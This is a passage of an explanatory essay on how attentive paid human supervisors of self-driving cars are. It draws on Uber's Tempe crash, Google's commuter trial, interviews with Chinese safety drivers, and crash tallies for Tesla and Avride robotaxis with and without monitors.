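Uber's closed-course drills included programmed mistakes, but the recruits knew that mistakes were coming, and Vasquez had done the drills eight months before the crash. After the crash, according to the NTSB, Uber required at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, including material on distracted driving, and made its operators recertify every year. Yearly recertification may be too infrequent if a few months of uneventful laps can undo the training. The outside firm that reviewed Uber's safety practices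 also recommended periodic unannounced checks on operators, which would have tested what they did on an ordinary night.

In the Volvo obstacle tests, 28 per cent of participants crashed even though all of them had been warned that the car might not react. The tests had no unwarned group for comparison, so they can't show how many collisions the instructions prevented.

### Google's commuters

In a well-known 2013 Google trial, commuting employees typed, groomed themselves or slept despite instructions to watch the road. According to Wired, Google concluded that it had to automate driving fully, with no reliance on a human.

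Wired's account is second-hand and gives no figures for how many employees took part or fell asleep. Like the Tempe crash, it shows that supervisors can lapse, but not how often they do. The commuters also had a day's work ahead of them.

Google gave up on selling a car that would share the driving with its owner, but its self-driving project, later called Waymo, kept testing on public roads with paid people at the wheel. The company may have believed that trained staff would stay attentive when commuters using its cars had not. Or it may have had no other way to test an unfinished car. Only the first explanation would count in favour of professional supervisors.

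### Safety drivers in China

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. The drivers had an average of 6.8 years of professional driving experience, and many had driven taxis or worked for ride-hailing apps. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months, and one said that about half his group had failed the exams.

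Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising a self-driving car took much more attention than driving. Few said that their attention dropped over time, and some said it rose. Hardly anyone described boredom. One driver came close, saying they felt "extinguished" after long spells of staring at the car, but they complained mainly about learning nothing. Fatigue from hours of concentration was a more common complaint.

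If these accounts are accurate, complacency is not inevitable. But Chu and colleagues did not measure anyone's gaze, and they warn that interviewees may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duty. Nine of the 26 interviewees had left the job and so had less to lose by admitting it, but the published results do not separate them from the others. Interviewees who answered honestly could also have misjudged their own attention, as Adam Caplinger did.

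Their working conditions also differed from those in Tempe. They drove on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a time, and some had an engineer in the car. Their cars often made mistakes. One driver described a software update with so many strange faults that everyone had to pay very close attention, which is what the theory of complacency predicts. The hour limit is unlikely to explain the difference from Vasquez, whose attention lapsed well within the first hour.

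Several drivers said they had learned more from being startled than from the classroom. One knew from his training that the radar often missed low objects, but found it hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He said he remembered the lesson after a fright. Many also said their companies lost interest in how well experienced drivers understood the car, even though each software update could change how it behaved. Engineers gave them only a rough idea of what each update changed.

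The interviews also describe pressure over when to intervene. One driver's company wanted its staff to be slower to take over so that engineers could see what the car would do, which resembles Uber's instruction to wait until a collision was imminent. Another driver's manager told drivers to act at the first sign of trouble. Of the 26 interviewees, 21 said they would rather take control themselves in risky situations, even if the car might be right. They sound much less willing to wait for the car than the Volvo volunteers who drove into an obstacle, although this is easier to say in an interview than to do on the road.

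### What the companies paid for

Chinese law held these drivers responsible for the car even when the software was driving, and some lost licence points for the car's traffic offences. Eight said their companies would punish or even dismiss them over an accident, and two-thirds thought their company divided responsibility unfairly. One driver said that if you take over just before a crash, you may be blamed for causing it, and if you don't, you have failed in your duty. Chu and colleagues accept that strict liability can make drivers take the work more seriously, but they have no accident figures to show that it does.

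The companies commonly judged drivers by miles, hours and accident rate, none of which measures attention well. The accident rate is a weaker measure than it appears, because an inattentive operator can easily avoid an accident by luck. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 500 hours, and its operator looks down a third of the time. Over 152 hours, the time Vasquez worked in autonomous mode, there is only about a one in ten chance that the car makes a mistake while the operator is looking down. About nine in ten such operators would have a clean record and might earn a bonus.

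Pay can improve attention only if the employer can measure it. Airports do this for baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, so that screeners see a threat fairly often and managers can score them. Uber could not safely have staged a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car on Mill Avenue, but it could have used its inward-facing camera to measure how much of each shift an operator spent looking at the road. It paid Vasquez the same whether she watched the road or not, so the crash provides almost no evidence about what would happen if a company paid operators for watching.

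### Robotaxis with a human monitor

Some robotaxi services have carried passengers with a human monitor in the car, so their crashes might show whether today's supervisors do better. In June 2025 Tesla launched a service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in front (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). The observer generally sat on the passenger side and could order the car to stop but not steer it. Avride, another developer, put its monitors in the driver's seat, where they had the wheel and pedals.

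The Tesla figures below come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's tally of crash reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA. The Avride figures come from The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

| Service | Where the monitor sat | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, with monitors, from July 2025 | Front seat | 19 | Two crashes, one needing hospital treatment |
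| Tesla, without monitors, May to September 2026 | No monitor in the car | 24 | At least one crash needing hospital treatment |
| Avride, up to May 2026 | Driver's seat | 16 | One crash, minor |

Tesla began removing its monitors on 22 January 2026. The higher crash count without them does not by itself show that they had been preventing crashes, because a fair comparison needs the distance driven in each period. The cars without monitors covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, with about one reported crash every 80,000 miles, but the 19 crashes reported with monitors can't be converted to a rate without a matching mileage figure. The roads and the software also changed in the meantime, and the robotaxi was not necessarily at fault in a reported crash.

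A remote employee was driving the car in five of Tesla's crashes, according to Motorhead. Two happened before Tesla began removing its monitors, so someone was presumably in the front seat too. In at least four of the five, the remote driver took over after the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. These crashes were failures of remote driving rather than lapses in supervising an automated car.

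Avride's crashes are closer to the Tempe case, because a person with full controls was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in Dallas and Austin in which the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow ones, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An attentive monitor may not have time to prevent a sudden swerve into the next lane, but should usually have more time to brake for a stopped vehicle, so crashes of the second kind are the better ones to examine for signs that the monitor was inattentive or waited for the car to act.

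Neither tally includes a finding about whether the monitors were watching. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 to correct software that might change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance, and The Machine Record lists no matching change to how the company supervises its monitors. Avride also said its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, which could be due to better software, better monitors or both.

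Avride's response to a smaller incident showed the same emphasis on software. The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over* describes a resident's complaint that an Avride car had killed a duck near a park in Austin and driven on. Avride confirmed that the car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. The company replayed the scene in simulation and stopped using certain streets around the lake, but its reported response did not explain why the operator had not braked. Even an attentive operator could easily have missed an animal so small and low to the ground.

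### Miles without a death

The best evidence in favour of paid supervisors is that deaths under their supervision have been rare. Uber's fleet drove more than half a million miles on the Tempe loop before Herzberg's death, and other companies had tested for years without killing a pedestrian.

Fatal crashes are too rare for this to prove much. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, and more than 38,000 people die on US roads annually, according to Wired, or about one for every 84 million miles. Uber was driving 84,000 miles a week in late 2017. At that rate, it would have needed about 19 years to drive 84 million miles. A fleet with poor supervision can therefore go years without a death, as long as its cars rarely make a fatal mistake.

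Nobody can credit a clean record to attentive supervisors without knowing how often they were needed. Suppose one fleet's cars make a mistake every 100,000 miles that would kill someone unless a supervisor intervened, and the supervisors catch 99 per cent of these mistakes. Another fleet's cars make such a mistake once every 10 million miles, but its supervisors are asleep and catch none. Both fleets would kill one person every 10 million miles.

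To estimate how many crashes its supervisors prevented, a company would have to simulate what its car would have done after each takeover if nobody had intervened, much as Avride replayed the scene with the duck. Counting takeovers is not enough, because most of Uber's had little to do with danger. The company could then compare the crashes its supervisors prevented with those they missed. Avride's public crash count would be the same whether its monitors missed 16 crashes and prevented 1,600, which means they caught 99 per cent, or missed 16 and prevented only 16, which means they caught half.

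### Which features of the Tempe job recur elsewhere

Rare failures are the feature of Vasquez's job most likely to be found in other jobs, because every developer of automation is trying to make failures rarer. When failures are rare, supervisors also often get no feedback when they stop paying attention. Uber's car drove just as smoothly when Vasquez was looking down, and anyone who approves a dependable machine's output without checking it will usually face no consequences either. Both conditions should weaken attention in other jobs, although the Chinese interviews suggest that frequent faults and busy streets can counteract them.

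Working alone is easier to change. Airliners have two pilots and some of the Chinese test cars carried an engineer, so someone might witness a lapse in those jobs, but Vasquez was alone. Even with an equally reliable machine, a lone supervisor is in a different position if the employer regularly reviews the video, because someone might then see a lapse.

Some supervisors have more than the few seconds she had to act. One who has ten minutes to correct a fault can look away for 26.5 seconds without harm, and needs only to check regularly. But extra time does not guarantee proper checks. The NTSB cites the passenger ship Royal Majesty as an example of complacency. It ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its officers had trusted a faulty satellite position for more than a day. They were trained professionals with plenty of time to check the position, but they did not do so properly.

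Other features were particular to Uber's programme. Its driver had repeated an 11-mile loop more than seventy times, which few supervisors do. Many supervisors also work with systems that sound an alarm when something goes wrong, but Uber's car gave no useful warning about Herzberg. A supervisor who can count on an early alarm needs quick reactions more than constant watching.

Supervisors also differ in how much physical danger they face. The Chinese drivers said they could not relax partly because they would be in the crash themselves. Vasquez was in a large Volvo, and the danger that night was almost entirely to a woman on foot. In September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Cybercabs with no steering wheel, and federal regulators opened an investigation a day later, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). Any human who steers such a car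 must do so remotely. A remote operator faces no physical danger, which removes one of the reasons the Chinese drivers gave for staying alert.
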